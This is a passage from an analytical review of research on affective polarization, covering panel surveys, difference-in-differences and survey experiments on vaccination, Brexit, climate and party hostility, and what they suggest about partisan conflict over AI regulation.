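People in the polarized clusters had less contact with people who held opposing views. Those in the progressive cluster were more likely to take part in collective political action, and those in the conservative cluster were more likely to argue about politics with colleagues and acquaintances. Dametto and colleagues recruited participants through social media and the sample was not representative, so the study can't show how large each cluster is among Germans in general.

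MIDEM also asked how important each issue was to respondents personally, from 0 to 10. On all seven issues, the hostility scores formed a V along that scale, rather than rising steadily as they should if people grow hostile because an issue matters to them. On climate, the average was above 5.5 among people who called the issue "not at all important" and those who called it "very important", and it fell below 3 toward the middle.

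Of those who gave climate the highest importance, 79% wanted stronger policies, while 71% of those who gave it a zero thought existing policies went too far. MIDEM suggests that the second group resented the attention the issue was getting. A zero may also express opposition to climate policy rather than indifference. On immigration, by contrast, most people at both ends of the importance scale wanted to restrict it.

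Comparing issues does not support a simple link between importance and hostility either. The two issues with the least hostility, gender equality and social benefits, were among the most important to respondents. These results do not refute Ginzburg's model, in which hostility over an issue falls as public attention shifts elsewhere, because MIDEM compared different people at one time and did not follow the same people as their attention shifted. But a poll in which people call an issue unimportant is weak evidence that they have stopped disliking the other side.

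### Cause, and the effect of asking

A survey taken at one time can show that people who disagree also dislike each other, but it does not show which came first or whether an older division caused both.

The conflict over vaccination in Austria probably grew partly out of older political divisions. Many of the Austrian panel's respondents had also taken part in May 2020, long before any vaccine was available. Those who trusted institutions such as the government, the public broadcaster and science at that time were more likely to identify with vaccination supporters 20 months later, and those who favored the Freedom Party were less likely to. Wagner and Eberl add that stereotypes of vaccination opponents may largely be existing stereotypes of people who vote for such parties.

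The effects of hostility are similarly uncertain. Willemsen and colleagues found that, among vaccinated people equally concerned about public health, those who hated the unvaccinated more were more supportive of excluding them from public places. Hate may have led them to support exclusion, but people who already supported it may also have come to think worse of the unvaccinated.

A thermometer question may create the groups it measures. Someone who has never thought of vaccination supporters as a kind of person will still rate them if a survey asks. Filsinger and Freitag counted anyone who put their support for the vaccines at 6 or more out of 10 as a member of the pro-vaccination group, but many people at 6 may not have felt like members. The three clusters of Germans who rated the sides differently without identifying with either would also count as polarized on a thermometer.

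Surveys are less likely to exaggerate division if they let people choose neither side. In Austria, those who chose "neither" held no strong stereotypes about either side, so forcing them to choose would have made the camps larger without adding much hostility. The money games are more prone to exaggerating division because they described the other person as vaccinated or unvaccinated, which invited participants to act on that information.

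Choice experiments are a stronger check because they present vaccination status as one of several facts about an invented person. Wagner and Eberl cite one that Bor, Jørgensen and Petersen ran in 21 countries, which found prejudice among vaccinated people against the unvaccinated but none in the other direction. The hostility of the vaccinated is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of survey wording. The milder hostility of the unvaccinated toward their fellow citizens is more doubtful.

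Researchers' choice of issues is also biased. MIDEM picked seven that were already at the center of public controversy, and the vaccine studies began while governments were debating mandates. Researchers would rarely run such a survey on a dispute over food labels or building standards. The evidence therefore shows that hostility can form around a scientific or technical issue, but not how often it does.

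No published survey appears to have measured hostility between supporters and opponents of AI regulation, and AI was not among MIDEM's seven issues. A useful survey would let respondents say they belong to neither side. It would also have them rate both political parties, so that researchers could separate dislike of a party from dislike of one side of the regulation debate. It should include questions about AI companies and the government, because people who fear AI may blame the companies that build it, much as unvaccinated Americans blamed their government. A survey that covered only fellow citizens could miss most of their anger.

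## Repeated surveys and what remains when attention fades

Researchers can find out whether disagreement or hostility comes first by surveying the same people at least twice, a design called a panel. A panel can also show whether hostility lasts after an issue leaves the news, although few have run long enough to do so.

### Which comes first

Suppose researchers visit the invented town with the fluoride dispute in spring and again in fall. Each time, they record how extreme each voter's position on fluoride is (D) and how much the voter dislikes the other side (H). They then estimate two equations:

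H in fall = a + b × (H in spring) + c × (D in spring)

D in fall = d + e × (D in spring) + f × (H in spring)

If c is above zero, then among voters who were equally hostile in spring, those with more extreme positions were usually more hostile by fall. If f is above zero, then among voters with equally extreme positions in spring, the more hostile ones usually had more extreme positions by fall. Both can be above zero, in which case disagreement and hostility may each increase the other.

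Neither result proves a cause. Angry coverage in a local newspaper might make its readers more extreme in spring and more hostile by fall, even if the first change didn't cause the second. Researchers who wait six months between surveys will also miss an effect that appears within a week and fades within a month.

A new issue removes one difficulty. Nobody had an opinion about COVID-19 in the summer of 2019, so such opinions can't have caused the hostility Americans then felt toward the other party. *The Political Impact of Affective Polarization* (Druckman, Klar and colleagues, 2020) builds on a survey in which the researchers had asked 3,345 people about the parties that summer for an unrelated study. They combined thermometer ratings, trait ratings, trust and social distance into one index of hostility to the other party. Between April 4 and April 16, 2020, they reached 2,484 of the same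 people and asked how worried they were about the virus, which of 14 precautions they were taking and whether they supported measures such as stay-at-home orders.

In counties with few cases, Republicans and Democrats who had shown little hostility in 2019 gave similar answers. Among those who had been most hostile, Republicans were less worried than Democrats, took fewer precautions and supported restrictions less. Hostile Republicans accounted for most of the differences in worry and policy support, while hostile Democrats accounted for most of the difference in precautions.

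Hostility made no statistically significant difference to worry or policy support in counties with many cases. Druckman and colleagues think people who face a real threat try harder to get the facts right and worry less about siding with their party. But hostile Republicans and Democrats still differed in their precautions, however bad the local outbreak was. The study also compared different counties at one time, so it does not show that the same people became less partisan as the virus reached them.

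The second interview included an experiment, which Druckman, Klar and colleagues (2020) describe in *How Affective Polarization Shapes Americans’ Political Beliefs*. The researchers randomly asked people to assess either President Trump's response to the pandemic or that of the United States. They expected Trump's name to divide the parties whatever people felt about each other, but the country's name to divide only hostile partisans. On a scale from 1 to 4, where higher is more favorable, their statistical model predicted these ratings:

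| Respondents | Response of the United States | Response of President Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats, least hostile | 2.42 | 1.96 |
| Democrats, most hostile | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Republicans, least hostile | 1.31 | 1.94 |
| Republicans, most hostile | 3.11 | 3.14 |

The wording hardly mattered to the most hostile people, who judged the country's response as if it were Trump's. The least hostile Democrats and Republicans rated Trump's response almost identically, so hostility mattered even where the researchers had not expected it to. The figures for the least hostile people should be read with some caution, because they come from fitting a straight line and most respondents were only moderately hostile. In these figures, Republicans also rate the country's response much lower than Democrats do, which is odd.

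The researchers randomized the wording of the question but could not do the same for people's hostility. Someone may have disliked Democrats in 2019 because they objected to government intervention, and then opposed lockdowns for the same reason. Druckman and colleagues adjusted for ideology, positions on other issues and news habits, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Some hostile partisans may also have given their party's answer without fully believing it.

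Druckman and colleagues expect hostility between the parties to have its largest effects on new issues, because party supporters had already taken sides on older ones, such as taxes and abortion, before that hostility grew. AI regulation is new in this sense, but it differs from the pandemic, when party leaders split early and clearly and hostile partisans could see which position to reject. Both parties are still internally divided on AI, so it is less clear to hostile partisans which position they should oppose.

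There is also evidence that opinions can come before hostility. Galais and Balinhas (2025), in *Affective Polarization in the Face of Crisis*, used a Spanish panel interviewed in June 2019, May 2020 and May 2021. Respondents said how likely they were to vote for each of five parties, and the researchers measured affective polarization by how far the other parties scored below the respondent's favorite. Unwillingness to vote for a party is not quite the same as disliking it, but the two measures correlated at 0.80 to 0.87 in a separate Spanish survey.

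People with strong opinions of the government in May 2020 were more polarized a year later than others who had been equally polarized in 2019. The difference was larger for strong approval than for strong disapproval. The published coefficients imply that, compared with people who thought the government was doing a "bad" job, those who said "very good" were 21 points more polarized in 2021 on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who said "very bad" were only 4 points more polarized.

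This result still leaves open the possibility that hostility came first, because Galais and Balinhas adjusted for polarization in 2019 but not in 2020, and a left-wing coalition took office between those two interviews. Some of its supporters may have become more hostile to the right at that point, praised the government's performance in May 2020 because of that hostility, and remained hostile in 2021.

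Earlier American data also suggest that beliefs can increase hostility. In the 1992–1996 ANES panel, people who started with more extreme core values tended to be more affectively polarized later. Core values are broader than positions on a particular policy, so this finding doesn't show that a dispute over one technical rule would have the same effect. The most plausible reading of all these panels is that beliefs and party hostility influence each other, and that existing hostility matters most when an issue is new and party leaders have divided over it.

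### Brexit after Britain left

Brexit identities have the longest record of any opinion-based identities discussed here. Britain left the European Union at the end of January 2020, shortly before the pandemic took over the news. Most Britons still called themselves Leavers or Remainers in 2025, so these identities lasted at least five years after Britain left.

It is much less clear what the identity still means to people. Someone who calls themselves a Remainer in 2025 may think Leavers are selfish and closed-minded, or may only be recalling how they voted. To find out whether the hostility has been as durable as the label, researchers would have to repeat the 2017 tests of prejudice and discrimination with the same people.

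Party alignment may also have changed since early 2018, when the Leave and Remain camps cut across the parties. If the camps now match the parties more closely, party loyalty may be sustaining the Brexit identity. If they don't, the identity has lasted without much help from the parties, which would be stronger evidence that an issue can sustain a group separate from them.

### Vaccination after the pandemic

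*Divided by vaccination?* (Filsinger and Freitag, 2025) compares surveys from Switzerland in early 2022 and late 2023. Hostility over vaccination had weakened by late 2023 but had not disappeared. Supporters of vaccination still liked each other and clearly disliked opponents, while opponents showed no such pattern. Opinions about vaccination remained distinct, but only supporters had formed an identity around theirs.

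In Austria, by contrast, some people did identify with the opponents of vaccination, possibly because the general mandate gave them something to unite against. Refusing a vaccine may not make people feel they belong to a group unless somebody tries to compel them.

The Swiss decline probably came from a change specific to vaccination rather than a general easing of partisan hostility. Jansen and Stutzer (2024), in *Affective Partisan Polarization and Citizens’ Attitudes and Behavior in Swiss Democracy*, found that hostility between supporters of different Swiss parties had hardly changed in three decades of data ending in 2023, apart from a jump between 1999 and 2003.

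The fall in attention to vaccination fits the policy-distance account, in which hostility over an issue declines with its salience. But people also had less to fight about, because by late 2023 the emergency was over and a neighbor's refusal to be vaccinated seemed less dangerous than it had in early 2022. The surveys can't separate these explanations. The difference matters for AI rules, because a rule that stays in force may still burden companies and users long after it leaves the news.

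The remaining dislike among supporters fits the identity theory better, since supporters were the side that had formed an identity. But two surveys of one country cannot establish that the identity kept the dislike going. In the six-country survey by Filsinger and Freitag, supporters already felt much colder toward opponents than opponents felt toward them, so their hostility had further to fall before it disappeared.

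### Spain's seven-point fall

In Spain, the second wave of the panel happened to coincide with the end of the strict lockdown. On May 11, 2020, areas with 51% of the population moved to a phase in which people could gather socially and more businesses could open. The rest of the country stayed under the old restrictions for at least two more weeks. Galais and Balinhas compared how affective polarization between the parties changed in the two kinds of area, a method known as difference-in-differences. On the scale from 0 to 100, the averages were roughly:

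| Areas | Interviewed before May 11 | Interviewed from May 11 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reopened | 50 | 42 | −8 |
| Still under lockdown | 46 | 46 | 0 |

The difference between the two changes is 8 points, which fell to 7 when the researchers adjusted for age, education, the local infection rate and other factors. This method assumes that the two changes would have been equal if neither area had reopened.

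A fall of this size within days is surprising, and the evidence for it has weaknesses. Each person answered only once in May 2020, so the averages before and after reopening come from different people. The results seem to have depended a good deal on who happened to answer on a given day. In the adjusted analysis, people interviewed on May 9 scored 14 points higher than those interviewed on May 7, although no restrictions had changed between those dates. Much of the gap between the areas after reopening also appeared over a single weekend, May 15 to 17.

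Galais and Balinhas explain the fall in polarization by growing agreement between the parties. Right-wing parties had been calling for looser restrictions, so reopening brought the left-wing government closer to them. People in the reopened areas saw the parties as closer together on a left–right scale and on three issues: Spanish nationalism, feminism, and freedom versus order. The researchers estimate that the change in perceptions on these issues accounts for 53% of the fall, and the change on the left–right scale for 42%. Life satisfaction and trust in other people did not explain the fall.

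However, the parties were national, so people still under lockdown could have noticed the same agreement. Perhaps they paid less attention to it because it had not yet changed their own lives. People may also have felt warmer toward the other parties first and then come to see them as less extreme, since the survey measured both in the same interview.

The pandemic still dominated Spanish life in May 2020, and fieldwork ended before the remaining areas could reopen, so the fall in hostility doesn't show what happens when an issue leaves the news. If the result holds up, hostility between parties can ease quickly when people think the parties have stopped fighting over a rule, even while the issue remains urgent.

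### Week-to-week swings on Twitter

Surveys months or years apart miss anything that rises and falls in between. *Affective Polarization in Online Climate Change Discourse on Twitter* (Tyagi, Uyheng and Carley, 2020) examined 38 million tweets about climate change, posted by 7 million users over 100 weeks from August 2017 to September 2019. Software classified 3.9 million users as believers in human-caused climate change and 3.1 million as disbelievers. It was right about 82% of the time in a sample of 1,000 that the researchers checked by hand.

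The software then scored how positive or negative each post was toward the user it mentioned or replied to. For every week, the researchers calculated an index for each camp, once for negative messages and once for positive ones:

index = (sent to the other camp − sent to own camp) / (sent to the other camp + sent to own camp)

If a camp directs 60% of its negative messages at the other side, its negative index is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it directs 30% of its positive messages at the other side, its positive index is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Subtracting the positive index from the negative index gives 0.6, and any result above zero means the camp was more hostile to the other side than to its own. A further calculation measured the size of the difference by comparing all the messages a camp sent to each side.

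Tyagi and colleagues report that disbelievers in climate change were hostile in nearly every week, while believers were hostile in some weeks and not in others. They counted 12 weeks of exceptional hostility among believers and 20 among disbelievers. During their most hostile weeks, disbelievers mentioned storms, fires and other natural disasters more often than usual, while believers used fewer disaster hashtags. A disaster may prompt disbelievers to attack people who connect it with climate change.

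The published numbers for disbelievers are hard to reconcile. The range printed beneath the chart is centered slightly below zero, which does not fit a group that was hostile almost every week. It also implies a lower cutoff for an exceptionally hostile week than the one in the text. The swings among believers are more reliable evidence than the claim that disbelievers were steadily hostile. That claim also conflicts with most of the European surveys, in which people who wanted more climate protection were the colder side, although users who argue on Twitter are hardly typical of the public.

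The series shows that hostile communication about a long-running issue can rise and fall from week to week. Twitter can go quiet for a week without anyone's feelings changing, because the most hostile users may have talked about something else. Researchers who happened to run a survey in a hostile week could mistake a temporary peak for a lasting change.

### Hostility that has gone and hostility that can return

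The cases differ widely in how long researchers followed them, and in several of them attention had not fallen much.

| Case | Length of follow-up | Had attention fallen? | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brexit | About eight years | Yes, from 2020 | Identity. The researchers measured hostility only in 2017 |
| Vaccination in Switzerland | Less than two years | Yes | Differences of opinion, and an identity and some hostility among supporters |
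| Vaccination in Austria | Four months | Partly | Identity |
| Spanish opinions of the government | One year | Partly | A link between strong opinions in 2020 and party hostility in 2021 |
| American parties | Nine months | No | Party hostility |
| Climate on Twitter | 100 weeks | No | Hostility that varied from week to week |

The American entry rests on one figure from Druckman and colleagues, a correlation of 0.76 between people's ratings of the other party in 2019 and in 2020. The people who were coldest toward the other party in 2019 were therefore mostly still among the coldest in 2020. The correlation does not show that the average stayed the same, because it would be identical if everyone had become 10 degrees warmer.

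Switzerland is the only one of the six cases where hostility between issue camps was measured both before and after attention to the issue had clearly fallen. Hostility there weakened but did not disappear. The Brexit record suggests that identities can last much longer, but dislike may not last with them.

Even when ratings return to normal, the hostility may be dormant rather than gone. Suppose that ten years after the fluoride dispute, voters in two towns again rate the other side at a mild 60. When someone proposes adding fluoride again, ratings in one town drop to 15 within a week. In the other town they fall slowly, as they did the first time, and mostly among people who took no part in the original dispute. Hostility had stayed dormant only in the first town, but no survey taken during the quiet years would have shown the difference.

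Party hostility seems to return around elections. Galais and Balinhas cite research by Hernández, Anduiza and Rico, who found that people see the parties as further apart when an election is near and that these perceived differences often shrink afterward. Filsinger and Freitag warn that the divide over vaccination could widen again if another pandemic brought the subject back.

To detect dormant hostility, researchers would need to interview the same people at the height of a dispute, after it had left the news and again when it returned. If the hostility was dormant, former members of the two camps should then turn hostile faster than people who had belonged to neither. If the issue doesn't return, researchers could show a random half of the panel a news report about it before asking for ratings. A large effect among former camp members and a small one among everybody else would suggest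 that the old hostility was still there. The half who saw no report would still need a neutral questionnaire, because a question about Leavers or vaccine opponents is itself a reminder of the dispute.

Dormant hostility could matter for a rule's survival even if surveys found almost none in ordinary times. A serious attempt to repeal a rule puts it back in the news, and the old partisan divisions would be most likely to return then. Researchers could still take the first measurement for AI regulation before most people have taken a side, as Druckman's group did by accident for the pandemic.

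## Experiments that separate policy disagreement from party loyalty

Panel surveys can track disagreement and hostility over time, but researchers can't choose who disagrees with whom. In an experiment, they can do this by inventing people and assigning each one a party and opinions at random, as in the choice experiments on Brexit. They then ask participants how warmly they feel toward these invented people.

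### Party, policy or both

*The Policy Basis of Measured Partisan Animosity in the United States* (Orr and Huber, 2020) reports three experiments of this kind. One participant might read about a South Carolinian who enjoys watching sports, is a Democrat and thinks the federal government should make it easier to buy a gun. Another might read a description that left out the party or the opinion on guns. Other versions mentioned immigration, welfare, abortion or the rights of same-sex couples.

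Comparing the versions helps separate two explanations for coldness toward the other party. If people dislike the party label itself, the label should lower their ratings of a person just as much when they also know that person's view on guns. If they use the label to guess what the person thinks, it should matter less once they know that view.

It did matter less. When each fact appeared alone, sharing a party had about 71% as much effect on ratings as sharing a policy position. When both appeared together, the effect of party fell by about 52% and the effect of policy by only about 10%. If a shared position on its own raised a rating by 20 degrees, the effects in degrees would be:

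| The description gives | Effect of a shared party | Effect of a shared position |
|---|---|---|
| Only one of the two | 14.2 | 20.0 |
| Both | 6.8 | 18.0 |

With these figures, participants would rate a member of the other party who agrees with them 11.2 degrees higher than a member of their own party who disagrees. Orr and Huber found the same order among supporters of both parties, even the strongest partisans.

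About half the effect of party remained. Participants may simply have liked people on their own side, but they had learned only one opinion, so they may also have been using the party label to guess at the rest.

In a further test, participants imagined seating strangers at a friend's wedding so that everyone would have a good time, and chose three facts to learn about each guest. Most wanted to know how the guests knew the couple, a personality trait or a hobby. Only about 20% asked for the guests' political party, and these requests fell by 30% when participants could ask about policy views instead.

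### What a position reveals about party

Orr and Huber conclude that common measures of partisan hostility may reflect conflict over policy more than dislike of a rival group. Dias and Lelkes (2022), in *The Nature of Affective Polarization*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from a national survey and four experiments. Their survey showed that the parties' stances are easy to tell apart on the issues used in earlier experiments, so a stranger's opinion on guns is also a clue to their party. A Democrat who gives a low rating to a fellow Democrat who wants looser gun laws may object to the opinion or may think the person is disloyal to the party.

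To separate policy disagreement from party loyalty, Dias and Lelkes compared "party-branded" positions, which people associate with a party, with unbranded positions on equally salient issues. Participants can learn from an unbranded position that they disagree with someone, but not which side that person is on. Branded positions nearly eliminated the effect of the party label, while unbranded positions reduced its effect on thermometer ratings by only about a third. The difference was especially large among strong partisans, as expected if they care about loyalty.

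In the next experiment, which is the most relevant to a new issue such as AI, Dias and Lelkes randomly tied unbranded positions to a party. These positions then affected ratings in the same way as branded ones. Positions that went against the party of the person being rated reduced the effect of the party label most. A fourth study repeated this result. In the fifth, the researchers checked whether participants had been using the disloyal position to guess the person's other opinions, and found that this did not explain the effect.

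*Is affective polarization driven by identity, loyalty, or substance?* (Orr, Fowler and Huber, 2023) shows how difficult it is to change what people believe about a stranger's party without also changing what they believe about the stranger's opinions, and the reverse. For example, participants who learn that Republicans favor some obscure rule may guess that its supporters are Republicans, and then guess what those supporters think about taxes. Orr and colleagues also found that partisans care much more about agreement than about loyalty when the two conflict. They see little convincing evidence that Americans value party identity or loyalty for its own sake, and think researchers will need new designs to find out whether they do.

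The two teams' results differ less than their conclusions. Dias and Lelkes also found that policy positions, counting every way they can influence a rating, had a larger effect than party on thermometer scores and about the same effect on how close people would let the stranger come. Both teams accept that people react strongly to policy disagreement, but they disagree about why the party label matters. The party-first account of hostility depends on Dias and Lelkes being right about that.

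The dispute may matter less for AI rules than it seems. On either reading, once support for a rule suggests which party someone belongs to, people will judge its supporters partly by what else they associate with that party. A Republican who favored a rule that had become associated with Democrats might also look disloyal to other Republicans, which would give politicians a reason to drop it. Supporters of a rule that isn't associated with either party don't face these risks.

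These experiments also test only a handful of issues, which may not represent policies in general. Anderson, in *Policy, Not Partisanship, Drives Affective Polarization*, addressed this by sampling 50 policies from a list of 261. Each of 2,822 people read six descriptions of invented partisans, each including one of the policies. This sample should contain more positions not already tied to a party than a list of famous controversies would. The title states the conclusion, but the work is a symposium poster that has not been peer reviewed, so it only slightly strengthens Orr and Huber's case.

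### Changing how people feel about real groups

People's ratings of a fictional South Carolinian may not reveal much about their feelings toward millions of real people. Other researchers have tried to change those feelings directly.

Casas, Menchen-Trevino and Wojcieszak (2022), in *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side Shows*, tested whether reading the other side's news makes people more hostile. For twelve days, they paid American liberals to read political articles on three very conservative sites, including Breitbart, and conservatives to read articles on three very left-wing ones, including Mother Jones. Participants had to read an article every other day and write a short reaction to it. The final analysis compared 505 people in this group with 279 who had no reading assignment.

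The participants did not become colder toward the other party or the opposing ideology, and their own positions did not become more extreme. But they seemed to become slightly more negative about people who disagreed with them on particular issues. They felt colder toward those with different views on immigration, said they understood opponents on climate change and the economy less well, and were more inclined to call opponents on the economy stupid.

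That result is weak evidence that hostility over an issue can grow while hostility between parties stays the same. Casas and colleagues measured attitudes toward seven groups in three ways, and about one of those 21 comparisons would pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance by luck alone. The effects were small, between 0.1 and 0.3 standard deviations, and they disappeared when the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The experiment provides stronger evidence that two weeks of hostile news does little than that it turns people against their opponents on an issue.

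The articles may also have been less provocative than the researchers expected. On average, participants rated the sites as fairly moderate, and fewer than 10% used uncivil language in their written reactions. A liberal who reads a conservative article learns little new about what conservatives believe.

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, tested how people respond when someone's opinion isn't what they expect from that person's party. In September 2025, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue that mattered to them, wrote down their position and discussed it with an AI chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to present itself as a Democrat or a Republican, and to agree or disagree with the participant. Using a chatbot let them combine any party with any opinion, which is hard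 with human partners because most people's opinions fit their party.

The gap between participants' ratings of the two parties averaged 47.5 points beforehand. The comparison group talked to a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them. Relative to that group:

- After talking to an opponent who agreed, participants had a gap 5.29 points smaller. They felt 4.27 points warmer toward the other party and 1.03 points colder toward their own.
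- After talking to an ally who disagreed, participants had a gap 3.12 points smaller, and 2.28 points of that came from feeling colder toward their own party.

Only the first of these changes reduced hostility much. In the second, the gap narrowed mainly because people liked their own party less, while their feelings toward the other party barely improved. Either change may be useful to politicians who want to work with the other party, but a society doesn't obviously become friendlier when everyone thinks less of their allies.

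Talking to an opponent who disagreed also narrowed the gap, by 3.02 points, even though that conversation should not have surprised participants. The effect disappeared when Kim and colleagues included only participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. They suspect that the effect came partly from instructing the chatbot to stay civil.

None of the conversations changed participants' own positions, and the warmer feelings did not last. When 1,627 of the participants answered a second survey at least four weeks later, the differences in affective polarization had disappeared. Only one effect remained: people who had talked to a disagreeing ally still saw their own party as further from them on the issue. Participants also found the surprising conversations less satisfying, so few would probably seek them out.

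When an issue cuts across both parties, such encounters also happen outside experiments. A Democrat who worries about advanced AI will meet Republicans who share the worry and Democrats who don't. The experiment suggests that these encounters make the parties slightly less hostile for a few weeks at most, and it is unknown whether the effect builds up with repetition. If the issue later divides along party lines, the encounters will become rarer.

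### Whether hostility makes people intolerant

Many researchers have assumed that hostility between citizens makes them less willing to compromise and less committed to democratic rules, but most of the evidence is correlational. A study in nine democracies, reported in AlphaGalileo's *Is Political Polarization Dangerous?*, tried to establish whether hostility causes these attitudes. Lars Erik Berntzen, a political scientist at the University of Bergen, worked on it with colleagues elsewhere.

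A survey experiment in the spring of 2022 covered about 18,000 people in Brazil, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents named the parties whose supporters they liked most and least. A random third then read that research shows the two groups of supporters have a lot in common, and had to write down at least three similarities. Another third read that the groups have very little in common and listed differences, while the rest did neither.

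Listing differences did not make people more hostile, and in several countries it made them slightly warmer. Listing similarities raised ratings of the least-liked group by about 10 degrees in the United Kingdom, 7 in Poland and between 3 and 5 in Germany, Sweden and Italy. The increase in the United States was about 3 degrees, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Ratings hardly changed in France, Spain and Brazil.

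Across all nine countries, people who had listed similarities were less inclined to avoid political opponents or discriminate against them than people who had done no writing. They were also more supportive of everyone's right to vote and of the opposing party's right to stand in elections. The exercise did not change support for aggression against opponents, tolerance of politicians who break the rules, satisfaction with democracy or intention to vote. Willingness to compromise appeared to rise, but the increase was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes.

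The results are less clear than Berntzen suggested when telling AlphaGalileo, a research news service, "We find a clear causal relationship." The exercise can show that hostility causes intolerance only if it works by reducing hostility, and writing about what two groups share may make people more tolerant for another reason. This seems to have happened in Brazil, where support for undemocratic norms fell slightly although ratings of opponents had not improved, and in France, where people became somewhat less inclined to avoid opponents.

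The results also differed a good deal between countries. In the United Kingdom, Poland, Germany and Sweden, the exercise improved some attitudes toward both opponents and politics. In Italy, people felt warmer toward their opponents, but several political attitudes worsened, including support for compromise. In the United States, neither kind of attitude clearly changed. Berntzen suggests that American hostility may have become too high for a brief exercise to reduce, and that this doesn't make the hostility harmless.

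The study's support for the assumption that hostility leads to repeal is weakest in the United States, where most of the debate over AI and partisanship takes place. It did not measure views on any particular law, and someone who would deny opponents a fair hearing might still want to keep a safety rule those opponents had passed. Of the outcomes it measured, willingness to compromise is the most relevant to whether the parties can write rules together, but the evidence that it changed was among the less certain.

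### Political messages about AI

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) used an experiment on AI policy to study why parties had not emphasized AI more, even though many voters expected it to destroy jobs. They surveyed 11,418 people between October 10 and November 4, 2024 (3,979 in the United States, 3,701 in Germany and 3,738 in Italy). The paper has not been peer reviewed.

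A control group of 3,304 people read no political message. Each of the others read one of three statements by an invented politician about automation and AI:

- The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote the technology.
- The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers.
- The balanced statement called the future uncertain and promised to do both.

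Participants had to answer questions about their statement correctly before they could continue. They then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, gave their reasons, and could choose one of three Change.org petitions to sign. The petitions took the same optimistic, pessimistic and balanced positions as the statements.

Support for intervention was already high in the control group, at 64%, and 45% were willing to sign a petition. Compared with that group, the statements changed the answers by the following number of percentage points:

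| Statement | Politicians should intervene | Concern about job losses | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

The messages had a less obvious effect on support for particular policies. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for redistribution, and there was weaker evidence that they increased support for regulation and education. But Battiston and colleagues found that people who read the pessimistic statement were more favorable to a robot tax than those who read the optimistic one.

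On petitions, Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces both mobilization and polarization. The mobilization finding doesn't hold for the pessimistic statement, which had no significant effect on willingness to sign. The study measured polarization by how many people chose the optimistic or pessimistic petition rather than the balanced one. It did not measure how supporters of AI and its critics felt about each other.

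Among people willing to sign something, the share who chose the balanced petition rose by 3.9 points after the optimistic statement and 6.1 points after the balanced one. Much of this increase occurred because fewer people chose the other petitions. After the balanced statement, the share of all participants choosing the optimistic petition fell by 3.4 points, and the share choosing any petition fell by 3.5 points. Most of the people who turned away from the other petitions seem to have chosen none rather than switched to the balanced one.

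Only about 3% of the sample actually signed a petition on the website, and about half of those signed the balanced one. The researchers could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so the table shows effects only on what people said they would do.

The statements mainly influenced people who had started with the opposite view, which is better evidence of moderation. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic about AI, while the pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic. Neither political ideology nor country made a significant difference to these effects. However, the statements increased polarization among people over 65, people with negative feelings about technology, and people whose work was highly exposed to AI.

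The experiment is a poor guide to what would happen if the parties took opposite sides. Battiston and colleagues invented the politician so that nobody would mistake the message for a real leader's speech, and their account of the design mentions no party label. Each participant also read only one statement, with no opposing reply. A Republican who hears a real Democratic leader call for protection from AI learns both an argument and a party's position. The statements were "unbranded," in Dias and Lelkes's terms, and their experiment suggests that people would treat them differently if they were linked to a party.

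The statements were also about work and wages. Someone who wants politicians to protect jobs may not want them to make developers test advanced models for dangerous abilities, and the two demands could appeal to different voters.

Even without party labels, the effects were brief. About two months later, 2,991 of the participants answered another survey, and the groups no longer differed in their demand for intervention or their support for any policy. In the meantime, Americans had elected Donald Trump and the German government had collapsed, which may have weakened the effect of a statement participants read only once. A real campaign would repeat its message for months, so its effects might last longer.

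Battiston and colleagues think politicians avoided AI because it was unclear who would gain or lose from it and because moderate voters gave them little reason to take a strong position. This explanation may fit 2024 better than 2026, when Roll Call described a rush in Congress to regulate AI.

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026), an experiment registered in August 2026, looks at another way AI could divide people. Wang planned to have 600 to 800 participants reflect on an economic group they belong to, a cultural group they belong to, or neither. They would then give their views on AI policies and divide $100 among four organizations that deal with different consequences of the technology. If thinking about class leads to different choices than thinking about culture, politicians could influence the dispute by choosing which to talk about. The sample is large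 enough to detect only fairly big differences, of about half a standard deviation, between participants who reflect on an economic group and those who reflect on a cultural one.

Neither design tests party cues. Researchers could test them by describing one rule, such as mandatory testing of advanced models, and randomly attributing it to Democratic leaders, Republican leaders, leaders of both parties or nobody. Participants would say whether they supported the rule and then rate other people who did. A partisan gap in support would show that voters follow their leaders on AI. A gap in the ratings would show that they had also begun to treat the rule's supporters as members of a party. The researchers would need to repeat both questions a few months later because the effects faded quickly in the chatbot and petition experiments.

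## Climate change as a case

The experiments on AI and party labels followed people for a few months at most, but polls and congressional votes on American environmental policy go back about fifty years. They cover both a period of agreement and the years after it.

In the early 1970s, environmental protection was not closely identified with either party. President Richard Nixon, a Republican, proposed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and signed the Endangered Species Act. *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues* (Karol, 2018) notes that Nixon's environmental reforms won massive support in Congress, though some historians consider his motives opportunistic. In 1988 the Senate unanimously ratified the Montreal Protocol, an international agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Four years later it approved the United Nations' framework treaty on climate change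 without a roll-call vote.

In 2023, Gallup asked Americans 24 political questions. The partisan gap was largest on two of them, which tied: whether protecting the environment should take priority over energy development, and whether the government is responsible for health care.

### When the parties moved apart

The parties began to separate in Congress first. Karol uses ratings from the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that scores each member of Congress from 0 to 100, mostly on floor votes. In 1969 and 1970 Democrats scored somewhat higher on average, but most members of both parties had mixed records. The parties gradually moved apart from the late 1970s, and by 2015 and 2016 most Democrats scored near 100 and most Republicans near 0.

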